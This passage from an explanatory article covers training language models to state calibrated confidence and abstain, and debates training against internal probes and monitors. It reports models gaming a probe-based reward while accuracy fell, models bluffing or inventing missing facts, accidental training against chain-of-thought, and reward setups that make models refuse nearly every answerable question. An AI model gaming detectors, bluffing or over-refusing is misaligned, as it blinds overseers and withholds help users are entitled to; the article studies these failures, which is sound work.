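The pharmacist can now order one test without redoing the whole calculation. The last line also gives the result that would change the answer, so the pharmacist does not have to trust the assistant's judgement that the case is close.

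The assistant can't fill in the third line from an error probe's score. It would have to write out its working and look for the weakest part. If it finds none, it should say so, because an invented doubt could send the reviewer to check the wrong thing.

Including a tentative answer saves time but can mislead. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 45%.

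This is especially serious for confident errors, because the tentative answer is usually the one that looks most natural. A reviewer who knows that 70 mg twice a day is the normal dose may approve it without thinking about the kidneys. When a mistake could do serious harm, the assistant can show the question and the doubtful step first, and reveal its own answer only after the reviewer has given one. This takes longer, so it makes sense only for a small share of cases. Developers who show the answer from the start should measure the reviewer's error rate under those conditions and use that figure for e₂, because a reviewer who is 92% accurate alone may be much less accurate when checking a machine's wrong answers.

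## Training a model's stated confidence to match its accuracy

A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 30 models' verbal confidence with internal measures of confidence and found only a weak match on individual questions. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a test of one narrow skill, stated confidence clearly rose with accuracy in only one of six leading models, Claude Fable 5, with a correlation of 0.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to state higher confidence when they were wrong.

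### Why guessing pays

Part of the cause is the way developers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so on average guessing never scores less than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, told it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date is right about once in 365 times, so under this grading even a random guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

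In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy. The researchers also had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This simple safeguard reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer who chose between models by accuracy would reject it.

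Their remedy is to state a penalty in the question itself. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 3 points when t is 75% and 9 points when t is 90%. This is the earlier rule for penalizing errors, but the model is told it in advance, so a guess is worthwhile only when its chance of being right is above t. When the prompt stated the scoring, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, so GPT-5-mini had previously abstained on some questions it could answer correctly.

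A penalty cannot stop a confident error, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. To prevent such errors, training has to lower the model's confidence in its wrong answers.

### The Brier score

A *proper scoring rule* is a way of grading probabilities under which honesty gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome a, where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is

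p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, and the term before it is smallest when q = p, so reporting the true probability minimises the expected penalty.

For example, a model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 50% and 0.30 if it reports 100%. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and a instead of its square, the same model would do best by reporting 100%.

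A model that chooses its own answers could avoid any Brier score penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence, because the term p(1 − p) is zero when p is 0. A training method therefore also has to reward correct answers.

### Adding the score to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model makes several attempts at each question, a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their method, RLCR, has the model state a confidence q after its answer and uses

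reward = a − (q − a)²

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.01. If the model reports its true chance p of being right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

Not every proper scoring rule would close this loophole. With the logarithmic score, the penalty is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, so an answer given with an honest 50% confidence would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. An answer that was certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would get a higher reward of 0.

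The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 multi-hop questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and answering it required two of them. They left out one of these two in a third of the examples and both in another third, so the model often had to answer without a fact it needed. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence in the answer.

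The table compares RLCR with ordinary training. The calibration gap is the average difference between confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten bands of confidence.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration gap | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | Calibration gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
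| Ordinary reward, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the gap between confidence and accuracy on HotpotQA, with almost no loss of accuracy. But a model that is right 62% of the time and always reports 62% confidence also has no gap, and its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. RLCR's confidence is more useful than that, with an AUROC of 0.69, but the output probabilities of the ordinary model's answers already had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA. So on familiar questions, RLCR mostly corrected the scale of the numbers. On the six other datasets, it also ranked answers better than the output probabilities did (AUROC 0.68 versus 0.60), although its confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average.

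Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers prompted the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty, its gap on HotpotQA shrank only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its gap was 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long.

They also trained models on maths problems, where RLCR reduced the gap from 0.26 to 0.10. Starting with 500 worked examples of how to analyse uncertainty improved calibration further, but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% with RLCR alone to 43.8%. The researchers suspect that the examples made the model lose some of what it had learned.

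### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

A simpler approach is to train a model on examples of abstaining. Developers ask it questions with known answers, keep the answers it gets right, replace the wrong ones with "I don't know", and train it on the resulting set. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a round of this training before reinforcement learning can help a model abstain on more of the questions where it should, if developers apply it carefully.

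The examples give yes-or-no labels to something that varies by degree, so a question the model answers correctly in 55% of attempts may get either label, depending on which attempt the developers recorded. The training also builds in one cut-off, whereas a stated probability lets the developer choose a cut-off for each use. Reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty for errors has the same drawback. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that each penalty produces only one balance between accuracy and coverage.

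A model also has to recognise which new questions resemble the ones it failed. The refusal training by Cheang and colleagues suggested that a model can learn this when it recalls little, but learns it much less well when it confidently recalls the wrong thing.

### What ten models learned about their own accuracy

Training on probabilities may have a similar limit. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. Without writing out their reasoning, the models answered multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The training and test questions covered different topics, so a model trained on surgery and psychiatry, for example, was tested on ophthalmology.

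The researchers took two measurements of each model before training it. *Accuracy* on a question was the probability that the model gave to the right option. *Consistency* measured how far the model concentrated its probability on one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H/log M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it spreads its probability evenly.

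Suppose a model is asked to pick Australia's capital from four options and gives Sydney 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.01. If it gave Canberra the 97% instead, its consistency would still be 0.88, but its accuracy would be 0.97.

The team then trained a modified copy of each model, with a probe at the end, to predict the original model's accuracy. The probe produced a confidence number from the copy's hidden states before any answer, rather than a statement in words. Training minimised the squared error of the prediction, a measure similar to the Brier score.

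Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test questions (0.04). After training, the correlation between the probe's prediction and accuracy averaged 0.73. But on the medical test, the probe's predictions for Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with the model's consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The probe gave high confidence to many questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing.

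On arithmetic, the same model's prediction instead correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The test covered multiplication by one-digit numbers, which is close to the additions and harder multiplications in the training set. When Yax and colleagues asked the arithmetic-trained models about medicine and academic subjects, the models' predictions followed consistency again. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the less a question resembled the training data, the more closely the prediction tended to match consistency rather than accuracy.

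Predictions began to follow consistency early in training but matched accuracy on the training questions only later. The researchers repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network to check that the probe was not simply copying the output probabilities. Predictions still followed consistency, but most of the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic disappeared.

Their explanation is that a model has access to its own beliefs but not to the truth, so it may be unable to tell a firmly held false belief from a true one. On familiar topics, the model can learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, as an outside observer could, but that knowledge does not carry over to new topics.

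This training largely fails to catch confident answers that are missing an intermediate step. If a model has no strong association for an obscure architect's birthplace, its guesses will vary and its trained confidence will be low. But if a shortcut takes it from the Sydney Opera House to Sydney every time, its answers will be consistent and its trained confidence will be high. The missing step doesn't change that confidence unless the training included similar questions.

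Calibration does not solve this problem either. Suppose a model gives 1,000 highly consistent answers, of which 900 are right, and its consistency is no guide to which ones are wrong. Reporting 90% confidence for all of them is perfectly calibrated and gives the best possible Brier score for a model with no other information. Under a penalty rule with L at 5, the assistant would still give all 1,000 answers, including the 100 wrong ones. To find those errors, it needs evidence that differs between right and wrong answers, such as a lookup or a better reading of the intermediate step.

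Developers can reduce the problem by training on questions like the ones users will ask. A model trained on many countries whose capital is not the best-known city might learn to state lower confidence on that kind of question. Developers could also base rewards on the model's hidden states, though that can make those states a less reliable sign of a missing step.

The study covers small models and short answers, and the difference between the two correlations was modest outside arithmetic, averaging 0.12. Yax and colleagues also excluded written reasoning, which could change the result. A model that writes "the Opera House is in Australia" before stating its confidence could retrieve Canberra.

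### A gap the model noticed and ignored

Training can also address a failure described earlier, in which a reasoning model recognises a gap in a question but answers anyway. In one maths problem, the task is to find the price of a 36-minute call from a payphone that charges 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the rate for the first sixteen is missing. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 404 questions that, like this one, lacked essential information. The model pointed out the problem in its written reasoning in nearly four out of five cases, but in 42.7% of those cases it still gave an unsupported answer, for example by making up the missing rate.

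The model abstained much more often when the prompt told it to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it was not. Li and Gu trained the model to behave this way without the instruction. They made a frozen copy of it, whose weights stayed fixed, and gave only the copy the instruction. The model being trained wrote 32 attempts at the payphone problem, and at each word-piece the training compared its probabilities with those of the copy. It minimised the average over all word-pieces of

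Σᵥ π(v) log(π(v)/π₀(v))

where π(v) is the probability that the model gives to word-piece v, and π₀(v) is the probability from the instructed copy. The sum is large when the model favours a continuation that the copy considers unlikely, such as inventing a rate. The researchers repeated this for ten updates, always with the same problem and without telling the model that it had no answer.

They tested the result on 744 questions about maths, history and science:

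| Qwen3-4B | Right on 340 answerable questions | Abstained on 404 unanswerable ones | Abstained on answerable ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| With the instruction in the prompt | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 problems | 90.0% | 76.7% | 0.9% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |

Training on one problem produced about 158 more correct abstentions and about 12 fewer right answers. The share of cases in which the model detected a gap but answered anyway fell from 42.7% to 4.5%.

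Training on six other unanswerable problems gave overall scores between 67% and 84%, compared with 87% for the payphone problem and 67% before training. When Li and Gu restored the missing rate and trained on that version, the model did no better than before. The smallest model they tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved for four updates and then got worse, ending slightly below the score it reached with the instruction alone.

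A probe of the original model's hidden states already separated answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.96. The same probe worked equally well after the training. So the training probably made the model act on the missing premises it detected, rather than improving its ability to detect them.

That is encouraging for cases where a model's own signals point to a gap. But a premise missing from a question differs from a step missing from a computation. Anyone who reads the payphone problem carefully can see why it has no answer. The question about the Sydney Opera House is complete, and the model may have no sign that it skipped Australia. The instructed copy would probably answer "Sydney" too, so the two sets of probabilities would agree and the model would learn almost nothing. Li and Gu acknowledge this limit. Their method needs a model that already abstains at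 least some of the time when told to, and for factual errors that the model doesn't detect, they suggest a stronger teacher or a lookup.

The method might help if the model writes out its reasoning and detects that it can't recall the intermediate step. It could then learn to stop there instead of making one up. Li and Gu did not test this.

### Learning to abstain too often

Training can also make a model refuse questions that it could answer. The risk is greatest when the reward scores abstaining as well as answering, for example when a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L and "I don't know" earns 0. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action* that a model trained this way can end up refusing almost every question.

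Suppose L is 9 and a model is 95% likely to be right on half of the questions and 30% likely on the rest. Answering is worth an average of 0.5 points on the first half and −6 on the second, or −2.75 overall. The model should learn to separate the two kinds. But early in training, the quickest way to improve the average is to answer both kinds less often, because the heavy losses on the hard questions outweigh the small gains on the easy ones.

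The model may then be unable to recover. Let s be its probability of answering, v the internal score that determines s, and q the chance that its answer is right. The training changes v in proportion to

s(1 − s)·[q − (1 − q)L − β(v − v₀)]

The last term is the usual safeguard against drifting too far from the original model, where v₀ is the original score and β sets how strongly the term pulls the model back. But s(1 − s) multiplies every term, and it falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. At that rate, both the reward for answering easy questions and the pull back to the original behaviour are close to zero.

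Che and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 500 trivia questions it could answer reliably, its median probability of answering fell from almost 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions in a comparison run, the model kept answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. Developers could easily miss the failure, because the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero as the model stops answering.

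A common training method also distorts the penalty. It scores a group of attempts at the same question, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 15 of 16 attempts abstain and one gives a wrong answer, that answer gets a score of −√15, or about −3.9, whether the penalty L is 1 or 9. When answers are rare, every penalty has the same effect as a penalty of 1. A model that should answer only when its confidence is above 90% would learn to answer whenever it is above 50%.

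*KARL* (2026) describes a similar collapse with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Once the model abstains on every attempt at a question, all the rewards are equal and it has nothing to learn from. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) counters this by adjusting the reward for abstaining as training proceeds. The reward starts from an estimate of whether the model can answer the question, then falls if the model abstains too often and rises if it abstains too little.

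Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, as in RLCR, and the developer applies a confidence cut-off only when the model is in use. They also recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score in the reward. With equal weights, the expected reward is p², where p is the probability of a correct answer. This is almost flat near zero, so a model gains little from small improvements on questions it nearly always gets wrong.

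With double weight on right answers, the 1.5B model went from answering 47% of questions to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers chose a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points, so the collapse may be less common with easier questions. Other teams have trained models with a penalty of 1 and avoided the collapse. But keeping the cut-off outside the model has another advantage. If the assistant refuses too much, a developer can lower the cut-off the same day without retraining the model.

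## Training on internal signals without making them useless

The rewards described so far depend on what a model writes. A developer could also base them on the model's hidden states, for example by penalising the model whenever a search finds no representation of Texas when it answers "Austin", or whenever an error probe gives a high score. But this can train the model to avoid setting off the detector instead of answering correctly, in which case the detector would stop flagging errors that the model still makes.

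The risk depends on how the detector enters training. In this table, the training pressure on the detector increases from top to bottom:

| Use of the detector | What training rewards | Gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when the assistant is in use | Nothing connected with the detector | The signal stays independent | The model itself does not improve |
| To choose practice questions | Right answers | Practice goes where the model seems weak | Errors the detector misses get less practice |
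| As a baseline | Right answers | Less noise in training | A poor probe adds noise |
| As a reward, read from a frozen copy | Text that the detector scores highly | Training can use answers that are expensive to check | Text can score highly without being true |
| As a direct penalty | Hidden states that keep the detector silent | The strongest effect on the model | The detector may stop tracking errors |

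### Detectors that do not set the reward

A detector can be very useful without being used in training. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, studied a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a number puzzle called Countdown. Given 97, 11 and 46 and a target of 62, for example, the model should write 97 − 46 + 11. After training on such puzzles, the model got about 55% of new ones right, and a probe at the end of its reasoning separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose the best of 16 attempts raised accuracy to 67%. Using it to withhold about half of the answers left a set in which 98% were right. A real assistant would not need the probe for this task, because a program can check the arithmetic.

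Training that doesn't use a detector can still change the hidden states that the detector reads. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies how rewarding right answers can teach a model to bluff. Before this training, the researchers fitted a probe to tell whether a question's answer could be derived, with a score above zero meaning that it could. In ten runs where the model's honesty collapsed, the old probe still usually scored derivable questions higher than underivable ones, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. But the cut-off no longer worked, because underivable questions now averaged between 2 and 13, and derivable ones between 22 and 27. An assistant that kept the old cut-off would have missed most of the bluffs, so developers should reset the cut-off after every round of training.

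A detector can also help choose the questions a model trains on. *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (2026) has a model write one solution to each question in a large pool. It averages the hidden states across layers at the start and the end of the solution and measures the distance between the two averages. The method assumes that questions with a large distance engage more of the model's computation, and it uses the distances to pick a small training set. During training, the reward comes from a program that checks the answers, so the model gets no reward for changing the distance.

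For missing steps, a developer could select confident answers to two-hop questions where the search found no bridge, check them against known answers, and train on the results. Some of these answers would be right, and the training would reward them like any other correct answers. This selection would leave out confident errors with a readable bridge, so the developer should also include questions chosen at random.

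Selecting among a model's attempts puts more pressure on the detector than selecting questions does. Yeung and Ramaswamy had their model make eight attempts at each puzzle and trained only on the four that the probe scored highest. The rewards came from the program that checks the sums. Accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance, but the average number of answers per attempt fell from 1.83 to 0.91. They describe this as learning to commit early and get it right. An average of 0.91 also means that at least 9% of attempts contained no answer, so using a probe only for selection can still change a model's behaviour in unintended ways.

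A *baseline* is what the training subtracts from each reward to judge whether an attempt did better or worse than expected. If attempt i earns rᵢ and its baseline is bᵢ, training strengthens or weakens the attempt in proportion to

rᵢ − bᵢ

The baseline is often the average reward of the other attempts at the same question, but a probe can supply it instead. If the probe expects a 70% success rate, a right answer counts as +0.3 and a wrong one as −0.7. A good baseline makes training less noisy without changing its average direction. If π(y) is the probability of attempt y, and ∇ stands for the rate of change as the model's weights change, the baseline's average contribution is

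Σ π(y)·b·∇log π(y) = b·∇Σ π(y) = b·∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. This works only if the baseline for an attempt does not depend on that attempt. Otherwise the probe's score becomes part of what the training rewards.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) turns this idea into a full training method. Its probe predicts the expected reward from the model's hidden states and the uncertainty of its word choices, so the method doesn't need a second large model to make the prediction. The researchers tested the predictions on four models, the largest being GPT-OSS-120B. Yeung and Ramaswamy also call a probe baseline safe, but they base this claim on algebra. They wrote code for an experiment but never ran it.

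### Features as Rewards

A program can check a sum or the name of a capital city almost for free. Checking a long biography takes a person or a language model with web search, which is too expensive to repeat for every attempt in training. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues used probes as a cheaper substitute. They work at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for inspecting and changing the internals of models.

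The team started with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 prompts that ask for long factual answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers, searched the web and labelled each claim as supported or not. The team used these labels to train two probes for monitoring, one that finds the words that make up a claim and one that estimates the chance that the claim is false. The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on new examples.

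When the monitor flags a claim, the model gets a separate prompt asking it to maintain, retract or correct it. If the answer said that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a correction would give Honolulu, and a retraction would tell the reader that the birthplace is uncertain. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's labels, grade the result, one for corrections and one for retractions. The reward is

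reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma judges the first two by reading the text. Retracting is easier than correcting, so the team also steered the training towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

During training, the model wrote a correction, a frozen copy of the original Gemma read it, and the reward probes examined the copy's hidden states. Because the probes did not read the hidden states of the model being trained, that model could raise its reward only by writing different text. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

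On 999 prompts that the team had kept out of training, the complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. It ran the monitor on each answer and chose each correction from 32 attempts. Of every 100 false claims that the original model would have made:

- 10 disappeared because training had changed the model, which made fewer false claims even without the monitor.
- 35 disappeared because the system inserted corrections while the model was still writing, and the model made fewer false claims in the rest of the answer.
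- 13 disappeared because the corrections and retractions dealt with them directly.

The other 42 remained. A developer who used the trained model without the monitor would get only the first 10. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's shorter account of the work, reports that seeing inserted corrections also led the untrained model to make 24.9% fewer false claims. Including the direct effect of the corrections, the untrained model's total reduction was about 31%. Roughly half of the headline figure therefore came from monitoring and correcting answers at run time, without changing the model.

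The monitor flagged 56% of the trained model's false claims. The system corrected 22% of those, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. About 15% of the monitor's alarms were for true claims, and some of these alarms may have led the model to replace a true claim with a false one.

The model did not improve simply by saying less. Without inserted corrections, it made 63.4 claims per answer after training, compared with 63.6 before. With corrections, it made 59.1, so shorter or vaguer answers might explain a small part of the improvement. Scores on ten standard tests hardly changed, apart from a 2-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

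Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and counted the false claims at the end. If it wrongly accepts a certain kind of claim, the probes could learn the same mistake and the final count would not reveal it. The team checked samples by hand, which reduces this risk but can't remove it. A count by people, or by a different model with different sources, would be stronger evidence.

The reward probes still worked after training. They chose equally good corrections whether they read the trained model's hidden states or the frozen copy's, although the team tested this in only one training run. Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might change the result, and Goodfire calls it "only a first data point".

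A frozen copy of the model would be less useful for detecting missing steps than for detecting false claims. A probe for false claims can examine how the copy responds to the text. But if the copy reads "The capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin", a representation of Texas in its hidden states shows only that the copy computed that step. The trained model might have reached Austin by a different route. The frozen copy protects the detector by separating it from the computation that produced the answer, but a detector for missing steps has to examine that computation.

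### A correctness probe as the only reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy also used their Countdown probe's score as the only reward. The program that checks the sums recorded accuracy but did not affect training. Over 100 steps, the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, and accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. When they started from an earlier version of the model, accuracy on a separate test fell from 29% to 7%.

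The probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on the answers the model gave before this training, but that did not guarantee accuracy afterwards, because the training changed the answers. In the probe's training data, correct solutions tended to have orderly-looking working. The probe had partly learned to recognise that style, and the new training made the model's working look more orderly without improving its arithmetic.

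In the run that started at 57% accuracy, accuracy stayed above 52% for the first 30 steps. By step 60 it had fallen to 39%, though the probe score was 0.95. A developer who looked only at the probe score would have seen steady progress. Checking some answers every ten steps could have allowed them to stop the run before most of the drop in accuracy.

The pair limited the damage by multiplying the two scores (reward = check × probe). A wrong answer scored at most 0.1 on the check, so it could not earn more than 0.1 however high its probe score was. Accuracy on the model's first answers was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% when the check was the only reward, a difference that could be chance. If this design were used for missing steps, with a probe that measured whether the bridge was readable, a right answer from a reliable shortcut would earn less than a right answer with a readable bridge. Training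 would then push the model to change answers that need no change.

The Goodfire project may have succeeded because it read its probes from a frozen copy of the model. The Stanford project also read its probe from a copy, but it reloaded that copy from the latest version of the model each round, so changes in the model's hidden states could reach the probe. The projects differed in other ways too. Goodfire's model was 24 times as large, its probes had learned from examples of good and bad corrections, and its reward included two further scores. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The Stanford result also comes from students who ran the failed training on one small model and one kind of puzzle, and did not repeat it on their larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model. The result is good evidence that this failure can happen, but the test was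 too narrow to estimate reliably how often it would.

### Penalising hidden states directly

In the designs above, the model learns from a score after it has written something. A developer can also add the detector's output to the training loss and calculate how every weight in the model affects that output. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, distinguishes this from using a probe score as a reward, because the direct calculation gives much stronger information about how to break the probe. It is unknown how much safer the reward version is. One commenter on the post expects the reward version to be worse, because it might make the model harder for other probes to read as well.

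Some direct training on hidden states works. Shi's method for updating facts pulled the hidden state at the bridge towards the state for the new country, and Qwen2.5-7B then answered more two-hop questions correctly. Shi had a specific correct state to aim for and measured success by the answers. After this training, however, finding the new country in that hidden state would be weaker evidence of a right answer than before, because the training had put it there.

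Balesni and colleagues came closer to penalising a missing step when they tried to make the bridge readable in Llama 3 8B, but this did not improve the model's direct answers. Even if the detector still worked after training, penalising every missing bridge would also target errors poorly, because in LLaMA 2 7B it would penalise nearly seven right answers for each wrong one.

### The argument against training on internals

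Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the standard objection in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), turned it into a rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on how the model produced it or on any technique for inspecting that process. People use these techniques to detect misbehavior, and training on them would destroy that ability where people need it most. Mowshowitz extends the warning to indirect pressure. If engineers keep changing the training until a monitor stops raising alarms, the monitor has influenced the model even though its score was never part of the reward.

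Byrnes (2026) agrees with both of them about language models, but defends one kind of exception in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. The example is human compassion. People can feel bad just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to something in the brain's own model of the world. Byrnes argues that this signal stays useful because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. Reward changes what a person wants, while experience continues to correct their beliefs. A detector that reads beliefs can then influence the reward without the reward directly changing what the detector reads.

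In February 2026 Byrnes added a footnote that weakens the claim. If such a system happened to behave badly in a way the detector missed, the reward could still make that behaviour more common. Byrnes thinks the design is worth studying but does not claim it would work.

Ordinary language models don't meet Byrnes's condition, since the same weights store a model's knowledge and determine its behaviour. Goodfire's frozen copy meets it in a narrow sense, because the reward cannot change the copy. The footnote still applies to it, since a false correction that happened to score well would earn a reward. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) asks whether the company's wider research programme breaks Mowshowitz's rule or is different enough that the rule doesn't apply, but doesn't answer.

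Nanda replies to the rule that all training uses an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that experiments should settle whether internal measures are worse than others. Some goals, such as having a model do something for the right reason, may also be easier to specify through internals. Nanda worries more about detectors that developers keep refitting during training than about a fixed probe. Repeated refitting could gradually make a model hard for any probe to read, whereas a newly fitted probe would probably still work after training against a fixed one.

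In the comments, Bronson Schoen replies that developers need at least one detector that was never used in training. If training on a model's answers goes wrong, developers may still find the problem in its reasoning and hidden states, but they have no deeper signal to check if training on the hidden states goes wrong.

Schoen's point seems decisive when a detector is the only way to check for something, such as an intention to deceive. Yudkowsky's and Mowshowitz's objection is also strongest there. It is weaker against Goodfire's corrections, because anyone can look up where Obama was born and find out whether the probes have gone wrong. For two-hop questions, developers usually know the answers already and can reward correct ones directly, so training on the missing-step signal would risk making a useful warning unreliable for very little benefit.

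*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) uses a numerical example to argue for keeping a detector for the final check. Suppose one in ten ways of training a model gives a good result, and a test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. Of 100 models, 9 good and 9 bad would pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being good. If a developer instead trains models to pass and the test is easy to satisfy, nearly all of them pass, and the chance that a passing model is good stays at about 10%.

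A weaker test helps less. If only 1% of models are good and good ones are twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is good to about 2%. The calculation also assumes that each new attempt is independent of the last. A developer who adjusts the training after every failure until a model passes applies the indirect pressure that Mowshowitz describes.

### A training recipe for missing steps

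A developer who wants an assistant to handle missing steps better can use the internal signal to guide training while keeping it out of the reward.

The training set should consist of two-hop questions with known answers, including some where the obvious association is right, as with Paris, and some where it is wrong, as with Sydney. Perhaps half should be questions the model answers confidently with no readable intermediate step in its internals, and the rest should be picked at random. The model may write out the step or look it up.

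**Reward the outcome.** One suitable reward is 2a − (q − a)², where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. This gives correctness double weight, as Che and colleagues recommend. For the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House, it works out like this:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 90% | 1.99 |
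| Sydney | 20% | −0.04 |
| Sydney | 95% | −0.90 |

None of the rewards depends on whether a detector finds Australia. A cut-off outside the model withholds the answer given at 20% confidence, so the model learns to support correct abstention but can't avoid every penalty by saying "I don't know". If the developer wants the model to abstain in words, training should reward this only on questions that the model gets wrong or that have no answer, and the developer has to watch for the model starting to refuse constantly.

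**Reward useful disclosure.** The model should be able to add a statement such as "I haven't checked which country this is in". A program can compare the statement with the conversation record, and a false one should lose more than any disclosure can earn. To discourage warnings on every answer, a true disclosure could earn 0.09 when the answer is wrong and lose 0.01 when it is right. If p is the chance of being right, disclosing is then worthwhile when

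0.09(1 − p) > 0.01p

which means when p is below 90%. The amounts are small so that the model never gains by giving a wrong answer in order to disclose it.

**Developers can keep some detectors out of training.** If a developer uses a search for the bridge to help choose questions, they can reserve a different kind of detector, such as one that describes hidden states in words. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) points out that the mix of detectors matters because of how much they tend to fail together. Two probes trained on the same answers at neighbouring layers would probably miss the same cases.

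A policy of separation needs technical checks. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes errors that exposed the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to training signals. One of the errors went unnoticed for a long time. The same could happen to readings of hidden states, so the developer should confirm that the program calculating rewards cannot access the reserved detectors.

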